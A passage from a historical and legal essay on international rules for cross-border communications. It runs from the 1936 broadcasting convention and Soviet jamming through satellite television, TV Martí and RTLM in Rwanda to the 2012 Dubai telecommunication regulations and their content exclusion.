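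The two treaties do not strictly conflict. The ITU Constitution allows states to stop messages but does not require them to, so a government can respect both treaties by stopping only what the Covenant lets it restrict. The Covenant also limits how far a state could go in carrying out the 1936 convention. "Good international understanding" is not among the aims for which the Covenant lets states restrict expression, so a government that silenced a private station under Article 3 would have to show a threat to a listed aim, such as national security. Baade argues that human rights law would now require a narrow reading of harm to international understanding and a high threshold for deciding what a broadcaster "ought" to have known.

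The test is stricter than its enforcement. Individuals can complain to the Committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, and states dispute how far the Committee's findings bind them. A government may also suspend Article 19 in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

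Article 20 requires states to ban by law "any propaganda for war", and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In a general comment of 1983, the Committee said that this applies whether the propaganda has aims inside or outside the state concerned. Article 20 therefore works partly as a duty on the sending state, which must ban broadcasts that call for war on a neighbour. It does not mention false news or threats to another state's internal order, so it omits the duties that made the 1936 convention most useful to governments.

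The drafters disagreed even on this reduced list. Denmark voted against the clause on war propaganda in 1961 and entered a reservation when it ratified, as did several other western European states. The United States ratified in 1992 on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. The Committee has tried to reconcile Articles 19 and 20 by holding that a ban under Article 20 must also pass the three-part test in Article 19(3), so a state must ban war propaganda but also show that each ban is lawful and necessary.

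### Answering a false report

A state that objects to a foreign report can also publish its own version. In April 1949 a General Assembly committee discussed a French proposal to add an international right of correction to a planned treaty on news gathering (United Nations, 1949). The correction rules became a separate treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the International Right of Correction* (1952). In the resolution containing it, governments argued that the right would help curb false news. States could sign from 31 March 1953, but the convention took effect only on 24 August 1962 (Dodis, *Convention on the international right of correction*).

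The right belongs to states, and it covers news reports that agencies or correspondents send from one country to another. Baade illustrates it with a 1987 case in which Novosti, a Soviet news agency, reported that the United States had developed an "ethnic weapon" that would kill only Africans. Had the United States been a party, it could have sent a communiqué with its own version of the facts to every other party where the report had appeared. The communiqué would have had to give the facts without comment, be no longer than the correction required, and come with the full text of the report and evidence that the report had arrived from abroad.

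Each receiving government then had five clear days to release the communiqué to the news organisations working in its territory, "whatever be its opinion concerning the facts" (UN General Assembly, 1952). If a government failed to do this, the UN Secretary-General would publicise the communiqué instead. The duty fell on the countries where the report was published, so it did not matter that the Soviet Union was not a party.

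Baade finds the procedure entirely unproblematic for free expression because it requires no government to silence anyone and no newspaper to print anything. It can also deal with slanted reports, because no one has to decide whether the complaint is justified. But because newspapers need not print the communiqué, editors could ignore it, and it might reach them a week after the story. By 2018 the convention had 17 parties and no state had used it. Governments can now publish a denial worldwide within minutes, so the treaty mainly offers other governments' help in drawing attention to the denial.

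### Propaganda and censorship

Governments in the UN kept returning to the 1936 convention. In December 1954 the UN General Assembly's *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1954) called it an important element of freedom of information and asked the Secretary-General to draft a protocol to update it. One new article would have required states to report facts truthfully and refrain from broadcasts that slandered other peoples. Another would have forbidden them to interfere with the reception of foreign broadcasts on their territory. Together, the two articles would have required each side in the Cold War to give up something it was doing. The United Nations' official record of the treaty's parties, also titled *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, lists no such protocol.

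The states that wanted content duties had a serious case. A foreign station could reach a whole population, and the receiving government had no legal authority over the station. Countries with money and powerful transmitters could do this far more easily, so "free flow" in practice meant that a few countries broadcast and the rest received. A false report of an atrocity could also start fighting before anyone corrected it. On this view, a sending state that did nothing was choosing to let its territory be used against a neighbour.

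Opponents answered that governments would enforce such duties in their own interest. Accurate news of a strike or a shooting disturbs the internal order of a dictatorship more than most lies do, so a dictatorship could cite Article 1 to demand silence about such events. A state also has to control its broadcasters to honour the duty, and many democracies did not want that power.

The Soviet Union's late ratification, in 1982, bore out some of these fears. At the time, the Soviet government was accusing Western stations such as Radio Free Europe of subversive propaganda, and Baade argues that it wanted a stronger legal position against them. Soviet officials sometimes treated any coverage of events in socialist countries as interference. In a 1984 internal paper on joining, East Germany called the convention an instrument in the struggle for "a new international information order" and found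 that joining would not require changing any of its laws. But the convention allowed accurate broadcasts that did not incite anyone, so it gave both governments less support than they had hoped for.

Four Western parties left the convention in these years. Baade presents the departures of France, Australia and Britain as a reaction to the Soviet move. The timing best supports this explanation for Australia and Britain, which gave notice in 1985, after Britain had objected to a series of Eastern bloc reservations. France left in 1984, saying that its broadcasting law of July 1982 did not appear compatible with the convention. That reason may have been convenient, but it was plausible, because the law loosened state control over broadcasting. The Netherlands gave notice on 10 October 1982, before the Soviet ratification had reached the UN, though the Soviet news agency had announced the ratification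 in September (Hansard 1982).

The two sides disagreed most sharply over who would decide whether a broadcast broke the rules. The 1936 drafters had given that decision to a court. The Soviet Union and its allies all rejected the court's compulsory jurisdiction when they joined, and Moscow also claimed the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests, even against conduct that did not breach the convention. Britain replied that if this was meant to change the treaty's legal effect, it was incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Under the Soviet position, each government would have judged for itself the foreign broadcasts it disliked, as it had judged telegrams under the telegraph treaties. The convention is still in force for more than thirty states. Mongolia withdrew its reservation on the court in 1990 and Czechoslovakia in 1991, but the UN still lists Russia's.

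## Jamming and satellite television, 1948 to 1994

The Soviet Union had been jamming foreign broadcasts for more than thirty years when it joined the 1936 convention. It began with the Voice of America (VOA), the United States government's foreign radio service, on 3 February 1948 and added the BBC that April. From then until November 1988 it was always jamming at least one Western station.

### How jamming works

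A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as a programme, so a radio tuned to the programme also picks up the noise. If the noise is much stronger than the programme when it reaches the radio, the listener cannot follow the programme. NZPA's *Russian jamming fails to block radio*, a news agency report from Moscow in September 1980, described garbled voices, buzz-saw sounds and distorted music.

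The Western stations broadcast mostly on short wave. Short-wave signals bounce off the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air high above the ground, and can come down thousands of kilometres from the transmitter. A government can send jamming noise the same way, which covers a large area unevenly. It can also put small transmitters inside each city, but their signal travels along the ground and fades within a few dozen kilometres. *Russian Jamming* (1959), an article in the American hobbyist magazine *Popular Electronics*, explained that three cities needed three jammers because one powerful transmitter placed between them would waste its power on thinly populated country. Local jammers were more efficient, but people in the countryside could still listen.

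According to Engineering Radio, a technical blog, each Soviet city jamming station had two sites. Staff at the first monitored a list of frequencies and switched on the transmitters at the second when they heard objectionable material. Jamming therefore relied on people judging programmes as they were broadcast, much as telegraph clerks had judged messages. When many BBC employees went on strike in 1985 and music replaced most programmes, the Soviet jammers had a day off, according to a short history by AIB, an association of international broadcasters.

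Broadcasters responded by sending the same programme on many frequencies at once. VOA was using 16 in 1959, and the jammers tried to cover them all. Broadcasters also had an advantage at dusk, because the ionosphere reflects the higher short-wave frequencies well only where the sun still lights it. For a while each evening, signals from the west could arrive on frequencies that jammers farther east, already in darkness, could not use.

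### What jamming cost and how well it worked

In September 1986 two Soviet leaders, Yegor Ligachev and the KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, reported on the jamming network to the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) listed 13 long-range centres and 81 local ones, with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. The long-range centres covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory, and the local ones had a range of 30 kilometres at most. The jamming covered, "with varying effectiveness", areas where between 100 and 130 million people lived. According to Engineering Radio, each city had 10 to 15 transmitters of about 5 kilowatts, which would total only 4,000 to 6,000 kilowatts for all 81 local centres. If both sets of figures are right, the long-range network had at least 85 per cent of the power.

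Every estimate puts the cost of jamming well above that of broadcasting. *Jamming Elsewhere*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times report, cites British experts who thought jamming cost Moscow $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the programmes. Such figures came mostly from the broadcasters' side, but one came from Poland. When its government stopped jamming in the 1950s, it announced that it had spent over a hundred dollars for every dollar VOA spent on its Polish programmes.

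The KGB tested the jamming in 34 cities and towns in April 1959. Its report, *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), found that people could hear VOA in most of them. In the suburbs of Kiev, the BBC's morning programme came through on 11 frequencies.

Jamming made Western stations harder to listen to and influenced which ones Soviet listeners chose, but it didn't stop them listening. The best evidence on audiences is the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, by R. Eugene Parta. Its figures are approximate, because they come from interviews with Soviet citizens travelling in the West, projected onto the whole population by computer simulation. In a typical week of the 1980s, about a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station. After jamming of VOA, the BBC and West Germany's Deutsche Welle resumed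 in August 1980, 51 per cent of listeners in one study said they tuned in less often, and they also listened for less time. By 1984 the weekly audience was back at its 1980 level, though people listened less frequently. Radio Liberty, an American station that covered Soviet affairs for Soviet listeners, reached about 10 per cent of adults a week in 1988 and 16.8 per cent in 1989, when it was no longer jammed. Most of its new listeners came from other Western stations, so the total audience rose only slightly.

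The Soviet government twice suspended jamming of the three government stations, from June 1963 until it invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and from 1973 until the Polish strikes of August 1980. Parta once dates the second resumption to 1981, but his survey data and the NZPA report both indicate 1980. The government had also tried reducing jamming around 1960. According to a 1960 party report in the Wilson Center's archive, Soviet radio had failed to win listeners back because it mainly offered dull talks and "mediocre concerts" while VOA and the BBC were on the air.

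Ligachev and Chebrikov proposed to stop jamming VOA, the BBC, Radio Beijing and Radio Korea and to use the spare equipment against Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe, Deutsche Welle and Israeli radio, which they considered openly anti-Soviet. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1987 that transmitters had moved from one target to another. Jamming of Radio Liberty ended in November 1988. An American engineer cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years* estimated that the Soviet Union shut down between 2,000 and 2,500 jamming devices. Moscow gave no reason for stopping. There had been no legal ruling, so money and a political thaw are better explanations.

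### Was jamming lawful?

The UN General Assembly's Third Committee debated jamming in November 1950. According to the minutes, *Third Committee 317th Meeting* (1950), the American delegate, Edith Sampson, argued that jamming plainly broke the telecommunication conventions that the United States and the Soviet Union had both ratified. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, replied by accusing VOA and the BBC of waging a "psychological war". He complained that the BBC had told Soviet listeners that an official price cut covered only luxuries such as cars and pianos. The Polish delegate compared the right to block such broadcasts with the right to stop opium smuggling. Lord Macdonald, for Britain, answered that a listener who disliked a programme could turn it off.

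The Soviet Union had a weak case under the telecommunication treaties. The clause on cutting off private telecommunications did not obviously help, since VOA was a government service addressing the general public. A better argument was that jamming harmed only listeners inside the jamming country, whom the state could have forbidden to own radios. But the ban on harmful interference has no exception for domestic listeners, and Sampson said that Soviet transmitters also jammed broadcasts to Poland, Hungary and three other countries. Jamming almost certainly broke the rule, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could do little about it. The ITU's *International Telecommunications Convention*, as it stood in the 1980s, made eliminating harmful interference one of the organisation's purposes. Its frequency board of five elected members could register frequencies and give advice,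 but it could not order a state to stop jamming.

On 14 December 1950 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 424 (V) by 49 votes to 5 (*325th Plenary Meeting*, 1950). The resolution condemned jamming as a denial of everyone's right to be fully informed regardless of frontiers, and invited governments to stop. It also invited them to refrain from unfair attacks and slanders in their own broadcasts. In its position paper *Freedom of Information*, the U.S. State Department considered this addition acceptable, though not strictly relevant. The Soviet delegate replied that states were entitled to defend themselves against "aggression by radio", and cited the Assembly's 1947 resolution against war propaganda. Czechoslovakia objected that the stations gave airtime to deserters and to people its courts had convicted.

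These complaints had some basis. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, a few Radio Free Europe programmes gave fighters tactical advice and hinted at Western help that never came. But the Soviet government also jammed ordinary news, and in 1986 its leaders acknowledged that VOA and the BBC tried to sound impartial.

In 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. In it, the signatories note the expansion of radio broadcasting and "express the hope for the continuation of this process". This is much weaker than the ban on jamming described in the Los Angeles Times article. The Act is also a political commitment without the force of a treaty. The same group of states made a firm promise only in January 1989, when they agreed in Vienna that their people would be able to receive directly and freely any radio service that followed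 the ITU's regulations. The Soviet Union had stopped jamming two months earlier.

### The technical rule for satellites

By the late 1960s, engineers expected satellites to send television straight to people's homes. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator and can cover about a third of the planet. Such satellites are hard to jam, because noise from the ground must either reach every dish or disrupt the satellite itself, which may be serving other countries. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have let a state act against unlawful satellite television even in outer space.

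Telecommunication officials had dealt with part of the problem in 1971. A rule that is now No. 23.13 of the Radio Regulations requires the designers of a broadcasting satellite to use all available technical means to reduce radiation over other countries "to the maximum extent practicable", unless those countries have agreed to it. A French satellite's beam, for example, is roughly elliptical and doesn't match France's borders, so some of the signal will land in Belgium and Switzerland. France must choose and aim the antenna to minimize this, but the unavoidable remainder, called overspill, is lawful. To serve Swiss viewers deliberately, France needs Switzerland's agreement.

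The rule gave governments some control over foreign channels, although it does not concern programme content. A conference in 1977 strengthened this control by allotting orbital positions and channels to countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, mostly for coverage of their own territory. The plan left little room for satellites aimed at foreign audiences.

On 9 November 1972 the UN General Assembly called for principles on satellite broadcasting, with only the United States voting against. On 15 November UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the subject by 55 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions. Its title mentions the free flow of information, but Article IX calls on states to reach or promote prior agreements on satellite broadcasting to other countries' populations, and makes advertising subject to specific agreement between the countries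 concerned.

### Resolution 37/92 and prior consent

The UN's outer space committee, which worked by consensus, negotiated for ten years without agreement. In November 1982, supporters of a text with consultation and agreement clauses forced a vote. The General Assembly adopted the text on 10 December as *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet bloc, China, India, Brazil, Mexico and most developing countries voted in favour. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Israel, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway and Iceland voted against. Canada and Sweden were among those that abstained.

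A state that plans a satellite television service for another country must notify that country without delay and promptly consult it if asked. Only then may it start the service, and only "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that conform to the ITU's rules and to the principles. Paragraph 8 makes states responsible for all such broadcasting under their jurisdiction, including by private companies, and for ensuring that it conforms to the principles. Paragraph 15 leaves signals that unavoidably spill into other countries to the ITU's rules.

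It is unclear whether this amounts to prior consent, a rule that a service may be directed at a country only after its government has agreed. The text does not use the word "consent". In the debate at the UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982), Mexico voted in favour on the strict understanding that prior agreement was essential, and said nothing in the text contradicted this. Chile, which also voted in favour, regretted that the negotiators had not clearly established the principle. Opponents read the text as requiring consent. That is the more natural reading, because a service that requires an agreement cannot start if the receiving state refuses to make one.

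Supporters argued that viewers had no real choice. Ecuador's delegate described a captive audience whose only option was to turn off the set. Lord Macdonald had considered that option sufficient in 1950. Colombia saw satellite television as the greatest imaginable danger of the "export of culture", and complained that the great powers had turned consensus into a veto. These were serious points, because a country without satellites could not broadcast back.

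The UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 34th Meeting* (1982) gives the reasons opponents stated in committee. The United States objected to giving every government, including totalitarian ones, an unconditional veto. Britain feared that receiving states would control the content of programmes. The Netherlands objected that states would have to answer for private broadcasters, and so would have to control them. West Germany argued that existing international law supported the free flow of information but not prior consent. France was closer to the supporters and could have accepted the text with reservations about state responsibility. It abstained because the vote was forced, and predicted that governments would pay less attention to a resolution without consensus.

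The French prediction was right. The resolution was not binding, many of the countries best able to build such satellites had rejected it, and the treaty Chile hoped for was never made. The Americans had also argued that nobody was likely to launch an unwanted service, because under the ITU's rules it would not get the protected frequencies needed to justify the investment. This argument applied only to satellites officially classed as broadcasting satellites. Dishes and receivers improved so fast that by 1989 homes could receive television from Astra, a Luxembourg satellite that used frequencies meant for ordinary telecommunications. Neither the 1971 rule nor the 1977 plan applied to it.

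Governments that wanted a veto over satellite broadcasts found other ways to get one. In 1991 STAR TV, based in Hong Kong, began broadcasting across Asia from a telecommunications satellite. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993, and in 1994 STAR's new owner, Rupert Murdoch, took BBC news off the beam that covered China. STAR needed the Chinese government's goodwill for its business, which gave Beijing more influence than the resolution had.

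### How country-of-origin control works

Western European countries had the same problem among themselves, since viewers in most of them could receive their neighbours' channels. In 1989 they adopted the opposite of prior consent, country-of-origin control, under which only the sending state supervises a service and receiving states must admit it, apart from listed exceptions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had more member states than the European Community, included this rule in its Convention on Transfrontier Television, which opened for signature in May. The Community included it in a directive, a law that member states must carry out, adopted in October.

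If a channel based in Luxembourg wants viewers in Denmark, the directive requires Luxembourg to make sure that the channel obeys Luxembourg's broadcasting law. That law must include the directive's minimum rules on advertising, sponsorship, the protection of children and incitement to hatred. Denmark must allow its people to receive the channel and cable companies to carry it. Denmark may set stricter rules for Danish channels, but it may not apply them to the Luxembourg channel on subjects the directive covers. The channel needs no Danish licence, and a Danish official who sees a breach must normally complain to Luxembourg.

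Denmark may act itself only through the directive's procedure for suspending a channel. The convention has a similar one.

| | Community directive, 1989 | Council of Europe convention, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Serious harm to children; incitement to hatred by race, sex, religion or nationality | Most breaches of the convention, with a fast track for the gravest, such as pornography or incitement to racial hatred |
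| Threshold | A manifest, serious and grave breach, after at least two in the previous 12 months | For the fast track, a manifest, serious and grave breach that raises important public issues |
| Notice | In writing to the broadcaster and the European Commission | To the sending state |
| Waiting period | 15 days for a settlement with the sending state and the Commission | Two weeks on the fast track, eight months otherwise |
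| Check | The Commission can ask the state to end the suspension | Conciliation, then arbitration |

The 1989 European convention requires news to present facts fairly but does not allow a state to suspend a channel for breaking that rule. The 1936 convention had required governments to stop false reports, but the drafters in 1989 evidently did not trust receiving governments to enforce truthfulness in foreign news.

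Britain used the directive's exception in 1993 against Red Hot Television, a hard-core pornography channel that a Dutch company broadcast by satellite. The government could not switch off a signal that came straight from the satellite, so it made supplying the decoding equipment or advertising the channel an offence. This cut off the channel's subscription income.

Critics feared that broadcasters would settle wherever supervision was weakest. The European Court of Justice partly answered this objection in October 1994, in a case about TV10, a Luxembourg station aimed at the Netherlands. It held that a state could treat a foreign station as one of its own if the station had set up abroad to avoid that state's rules. The objection about culture was harder to answer. Denmark voted against the directive partly because it thought the Community should not regulate culture.

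Country-of-origin control was possible because the participants had agreed on minimum standards and had courts to settle disputes. The states voting in 1982 had neither. The arrangement also depends on political trust. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union used economic sanctions to ban the Russian state channel RT, bypassing the suspension procedure in its television rules, even though France had licensed one of RT's services.

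### TV Martí

In March 1990 the United States, which had opposed prior consent on principle, began TV Martí, a television service to Cuba that the Cuban government was certain to refuse. It broadcast from a balloon tethered about three kilometres above the Florida Keys, because television signals travel in nearly straight lines and needed that height to reach Havana, less than 200 kilometres away. Cuba jammed the service as soon as it began. This took only a few transmitters near the viewers, because TV Martí used a single channel. The Soviet Ministry of Defence's *21 July 1990 (No 0747) Cuba* (1990) shows that Cuba asked a visiting Soviet delegation for help that May and reported some success with adapted Cuban and Soviet equipment. The Soviet Union had closed its own jamming network eighteen months earlier.

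Cuba had a better legal case for jamming than the Soviet Union had had. The Radio Regulations accept short-wave broadcasting to foreign audiences, but on the frequencies TV Martí used, they limit a station "in principle" to the power needed for a good national service. TV Martí had no national audience, and the ITU's frequency board found in 1990 that it broke this rule. The United States could therefore hardly invoke the ban on harmful interference, which protects only services that comply with the regulations.

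The American side could answer that the rule existed to prevent interference, that TV Martí caused none because it used a vacant channel in the early hours, and that the words "in principle" left room for exceptions. Its main argument was that Cubans were entitled to receive information regardless of frontiers and that their government allowed them no independent television. Cuba replied that a hostile neighbour was using public money to undermine its government, which no state would accept from abroad. The rights argument supported Cubans' claims against their own government but did not entitle the United States to a channel under the ITU's rules.

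After the United States began broadcasting TV Martí to Cuba from aircraft, the ITU's 2007 radio conference concluded that an aircraft station that broadcasts only to another country, without that country's agreement, does not conform to the Radio Regulations. The ITU, a technical body, had thus adopted for these stations something close to the prior consent rule that the United States rejected in 1982. TV Martí continued anyway, with few viewers. In telephone surveys from 2003, fewer than 2 per cent of Cubans said that they had tuned in to TV Martí or its radio counterpart in the past week, though some who had were probably afraid to admit it.

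### RTLM and the decision not to jam

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station founded by allies of the president, urged listeners on, broadcast the names of people to be killed and told militias where they were hiding. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the small UN force there, asked for someone to jam the station.

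American officials considered jamming radio broadcasts during the Rwandan genocide but rejected the idea. In a memorandum of 5 May 1994, Frank Wisner, a senior Pentagon official, called jamming "ineffective and expensive". He wrote that international legal conventions complicated it, that Rwanda's mountains would weaken it, and that the only suitable aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and needed a fairly safe area to operate in. The conventions covered telecommunications and freedom of expression. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) describes international law as a small but significant reason for the decision, behind more practical ones.

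The argument against jamming RTLM was that governments that had condemned jamming for forty years would damage the principle of free flow by doing it themselves, and that others would copy them with worse motives. But the principle did not protect RTLM, because Rwanda was bound by the Covenant's duty to ban incitement and the Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime. The case also differed from Soviet jamming, because RTLM was a Rwandan station broadcasting to Rwandans and the jamming would have come from outside.

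State sovereignty was therefore the more serious legal obstacle, because outsiders would have been interfering with a station on the territory of a state whose government did not want to stop the broadcasts. The UN Security Council could have removed this obstacle. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows it to order the interruption of "radio, and other means of communication", and Dale (2001) argues that the Council may authorise the jamming of broadcasts that incite violence. In May 1994 the Council, on which Rwanda held a seat that year, imposed an arms embargo on the country but took no action against the radio station.

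The practical objections to jamming RTLM varied in strength. At Wisner's price, flying a jamming aircraft around the clock from 5 May to mid-July would have cost about $14 million, not counting support or the risk to crews. That was far less than the Soviet Union had spent on jamming, and RTLM used only a few frequencies. The hills were a real difficulty, but an aircraft overhead would have avoided much of it.

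It is harder to say how many lives jamming would have saved. In 2014 the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of the participation in the violence to the broadcasts. Critics reply that reception is a poor guide to who was listening, and that including it does not improve predictions of where people took part. By 5 May the killing had gone on for four weeks, and much of the harm was done. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, most of the killing would have happened without the station, but jamming it a month earlier could have saved thousands of people.

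A UN tribunal later convicted several people for RTLM's broadcasts. *Radio in the Rwandan Genocide* (1998) quotes a tribunal official, Alan Sigg, as saying that journalists who incited killings were guilty under international law. In October 1997, NATO troops in Bosnia seized transmitters that Bosnian Serb hardliners were using to stir up hostility to the peacekeepers. The troops relied on powers from the peace agreement the warring sides had signed, so they did not have to settle whether a state may silence a foreign station without the consent of the station's government.

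## Whether international rules should cover internet content, 1988 to 2026

Telecommunication officials meeting in Melbourne signed the International Telecommunication Regulations on 9 December 1988, rewriting the rules for international telephone, telegraph and data services. The treaty took effect in July 1990. It doesn't mention the internet, which then linked mainly universities and laboratories, and it has no rules on what people may send each other.

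Much of the 1988 text concerns how countries share the price of international calls. When someone in the United States telephoned Egypt, the American company collected the price of the call and paid the Egyptian administration an agreed share for delivering it. Rich countries made more calls than they received, so these payments gave many poorer governments a steady income in dollars. By the mid-1990s American companies were paying foreign carriers roughly $5 billion a year more than they received from them.

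The 1988 regulations added little on blocking. Article 7 repeats the duty to give notice of a suspension of service and also requires the state to report when service returns to normal. Article 9, which let operators make special arrangements outside the ordinary rules, had far more effect. Companies used it to lease lines between countries on privately negotiated terms, and much of the early international internet ran over these lines. Twenty years later, people were sending email and making calls over networks that the regulations barely covered, and telephone administrations were losing the income those regulations had secured.

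According to Hill (2014), in *The New International Telecommunication Regulations and the Internet*, calls to revise the regulations began in 1998, and the early ones concerned economic issues such as the market power of large operators. Governments held a conference on the revision in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012, and Hill headed the secretariat team that dealt with the substance of the talks.

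### What governments proposed in Dubai

Some proposals were still about money. The association of Europe's large telephone companies wanted the businesses that send the most traffic, such as video sites, to pay the networks that deliver it. European governments did not take up the idea, but some African and Arab states liked it because it would have replaced part of the income they were losing.

Russia went further, proposing that all member states should have equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of names and addresses, and a sovereign right to regulate the "national Internet segment". The proposal was partly a complaint about American control, because ICANN, a Californian non-profit corporation, coordinated names and addresses under a contract with the United States government. During the conference Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several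 others prepared a similar joint text. The text leaked, and its sponsors withdrew it within days.

African and Arab states also wanted articles on spam and network security. Spam was expensive for countries whose few international links were costly, because it used up capacity their operators had paid for.

The proposal closest to open censorship came from Russia earlier in the preparations. Under it, states would have guaranteed unrestricted use of international telecommunications, except where people used them to interfere in another state's internal affairs, to undermine its sovereignty or security, or to reveal sensitive information. The stoppage clause in the ITU's Constitution lets a state protect itself, but this draft would also have protected other states, much as the 1936 broadcasting convention did. Its exceptions could have covered true reports.

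### Writing content out of the treaty

The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had said repeatedly that the conference was not about content, and Western delegations wanted this written into the treaty. They obtained a content exclusion in Article 1 of the 2012 regulations, which provides that the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". Delegates also made the language more technical elsewhere, changing the spam article to one on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" and the security article to one on the security and robustness of networks.

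| Provision of the 2012 text | What it does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Recognises member states' right of access to international telecommunication services | Gives a right to governments, when access rights should belong to people |
| Article 1 | Excludes content | "Content" has no definition |
| Article 6 | States shall endeavour to ensure secure and robust networks and avoid technical harm to them | "Security" has no definition |
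| Article 7 | States "should endeavour" to prevent the spread of unsolicited bulk messages | Governments may have to read messages to identify them |
| Resolution 3 | Non-binding; supports an equal role for all governments in internet governance | Brings the internet into a treaty conference that was supposed to leave it out |

African states proposed the right of access in the preamble, with support from countries under American sanctions. Sudan and Cuba complained that sanctions kept their people from using ordinary online services. When one state withheld a service from another, the clauses on stoppage and suspension had only ever required notice.

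### Eighty-nine signatures

Touré had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. Late on the night of 12 December the chairman, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegates to raise their cards to gauge support for the internet resolution. He then treated the resolution as adopted. When a delegate asked whether that had been a vote, he said no. The next day Iran called for a formal vote on the right of access, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. The United States announced that it could not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others soon said the same.

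On 14 December, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty did so, fewer than half of the ITU's 193 members at the time. Russia, China, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and most Arab states signed. The United States, Japan, Australia, India and most of the European Union did not. Some of the delegations that did not sign, including India's, had not rejected the treaty but said they needed to consult their governments first.

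The 2012 text took effect on 1 January 2015 among the states that had accepted it, while the 1988 text still governs relations with those that had not. In a foreword to Hill's book, Rolf Weber, a law professor at Zurich, had warned that this would cause "undesirable fragmentation". The split seems to have done little practical damage, mainly because neither text governs much of what operators now do under private contracts.

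### Was Dubai a censorship project?

Critics noted that Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Iran, the governments pushing hardest for international rules, all censored the internet at home. They argued that the proposals on sovereignty would give that practice the approval of a UN treaty. The American delegation argued that spam is a form of content, so rules against it would open the way to rules on political and cultural speech. Critics also objected that the conference, which its organisers had said was not about the internet, adopted a resolution about it and another calling for periodic reviews, each of which would be a chance to go further. Concern extended well beyond activists, and during the conference the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution in favour of an internet free from government control.

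Hill rejects the charge and considers much of the criticism of the conference and the treaty unjustified. As a former ITU official, he had a stake in the conference's reputation, but the treaty supports much of his answer. It excludes content, and under its article on spam governments only "should endeavour" to act, which is very weak wording for a treaty. The treaty gave governments no new power to block foreign websites, because the ITU Constitution already let them cut off communications that broke their laws. The United States and Britain had accepted that clause long before.

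In his foreword, Weber wrote that it had become particularly clear in Dubai that a substantial number of countries wanted a deeper role in running the internet, mostly on national security grounds, and that terms such as "security" were open to discretionary interpretation.

Critics were largely judging the proposals, several of which would have helped governments justify censorship, while Hill is defending the text that delegates adopted after the worst proposals were dropped. Hill has the better case on that text, but public pressure probably helped weaken it, and the critics can fairly claim some credit for that.

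A treaty might still do harm by making censorship look respectable. A government that censors may find it easier to answer foreign complaints if it can cite a UN agreement on spam, even one that gives it no new power. But it is hard to find a case since 2015 in which a government has needed this argument.

### Can a treaty exclude content and still regulate spam?

Suppose a dissident in exile emails an unsolicited report on a massacre to 200,000 addresses in her home country. Her former government cites Article 7 and asks the country where she now lives to stop her. That country can refuse, because Article 7 only encourages it to act and Article 1 rules out reading the regulations as a duty to suppress a political report. But the wording gives the request some support. Article 7 covers the "propagation" of bulk messages and encourages states to cooperate, so it works as a weak duty on the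 state where the messages originate, and it has no exception for messages that people might want to read.

An operator can in principle identify spam without judging what it says, by counting how many messages a sender issues, checking whether the return address is forged and seeing whether other networks have complained. But filters also examine the words, since a familiar sales pitch is good evidence of spam. The 2003 American statute on unwanted email also depends on content, because it applies to messages with a commercial purpose. This supports the American claim that rules on spam are rules on content. However, the statute has not led to political censorship, which weakens the claim that such rules do.

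Security raises the same difficulty. To find malicious code, an operator may compare passing data with a list of known patterns, which does not require anyone to evaluate an opinion. With a different list, the same machine can search for banned phrases. Governments also disagree about what security means. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia and China, signed an agreement on information security. The threats it lists include information harmful to other states' political systems and to their "spiritual, moral and cultural" life. The Dubai article mentions only networks and technical harm, so it does not cover that meaning of security.

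A content exclusion can therefore limit governments' commitments under a treaty, but not how they use the equipment they install to comply. The 2012 text has no provision limiting that use. Drafters who wanted such limits could have defined bulk messages by the sender's conduct, exempted non-commercial messages and required governments to tell senders what they had blocked. The old telegraph rules included a version of this notice requirement.

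### Doha and the regulations

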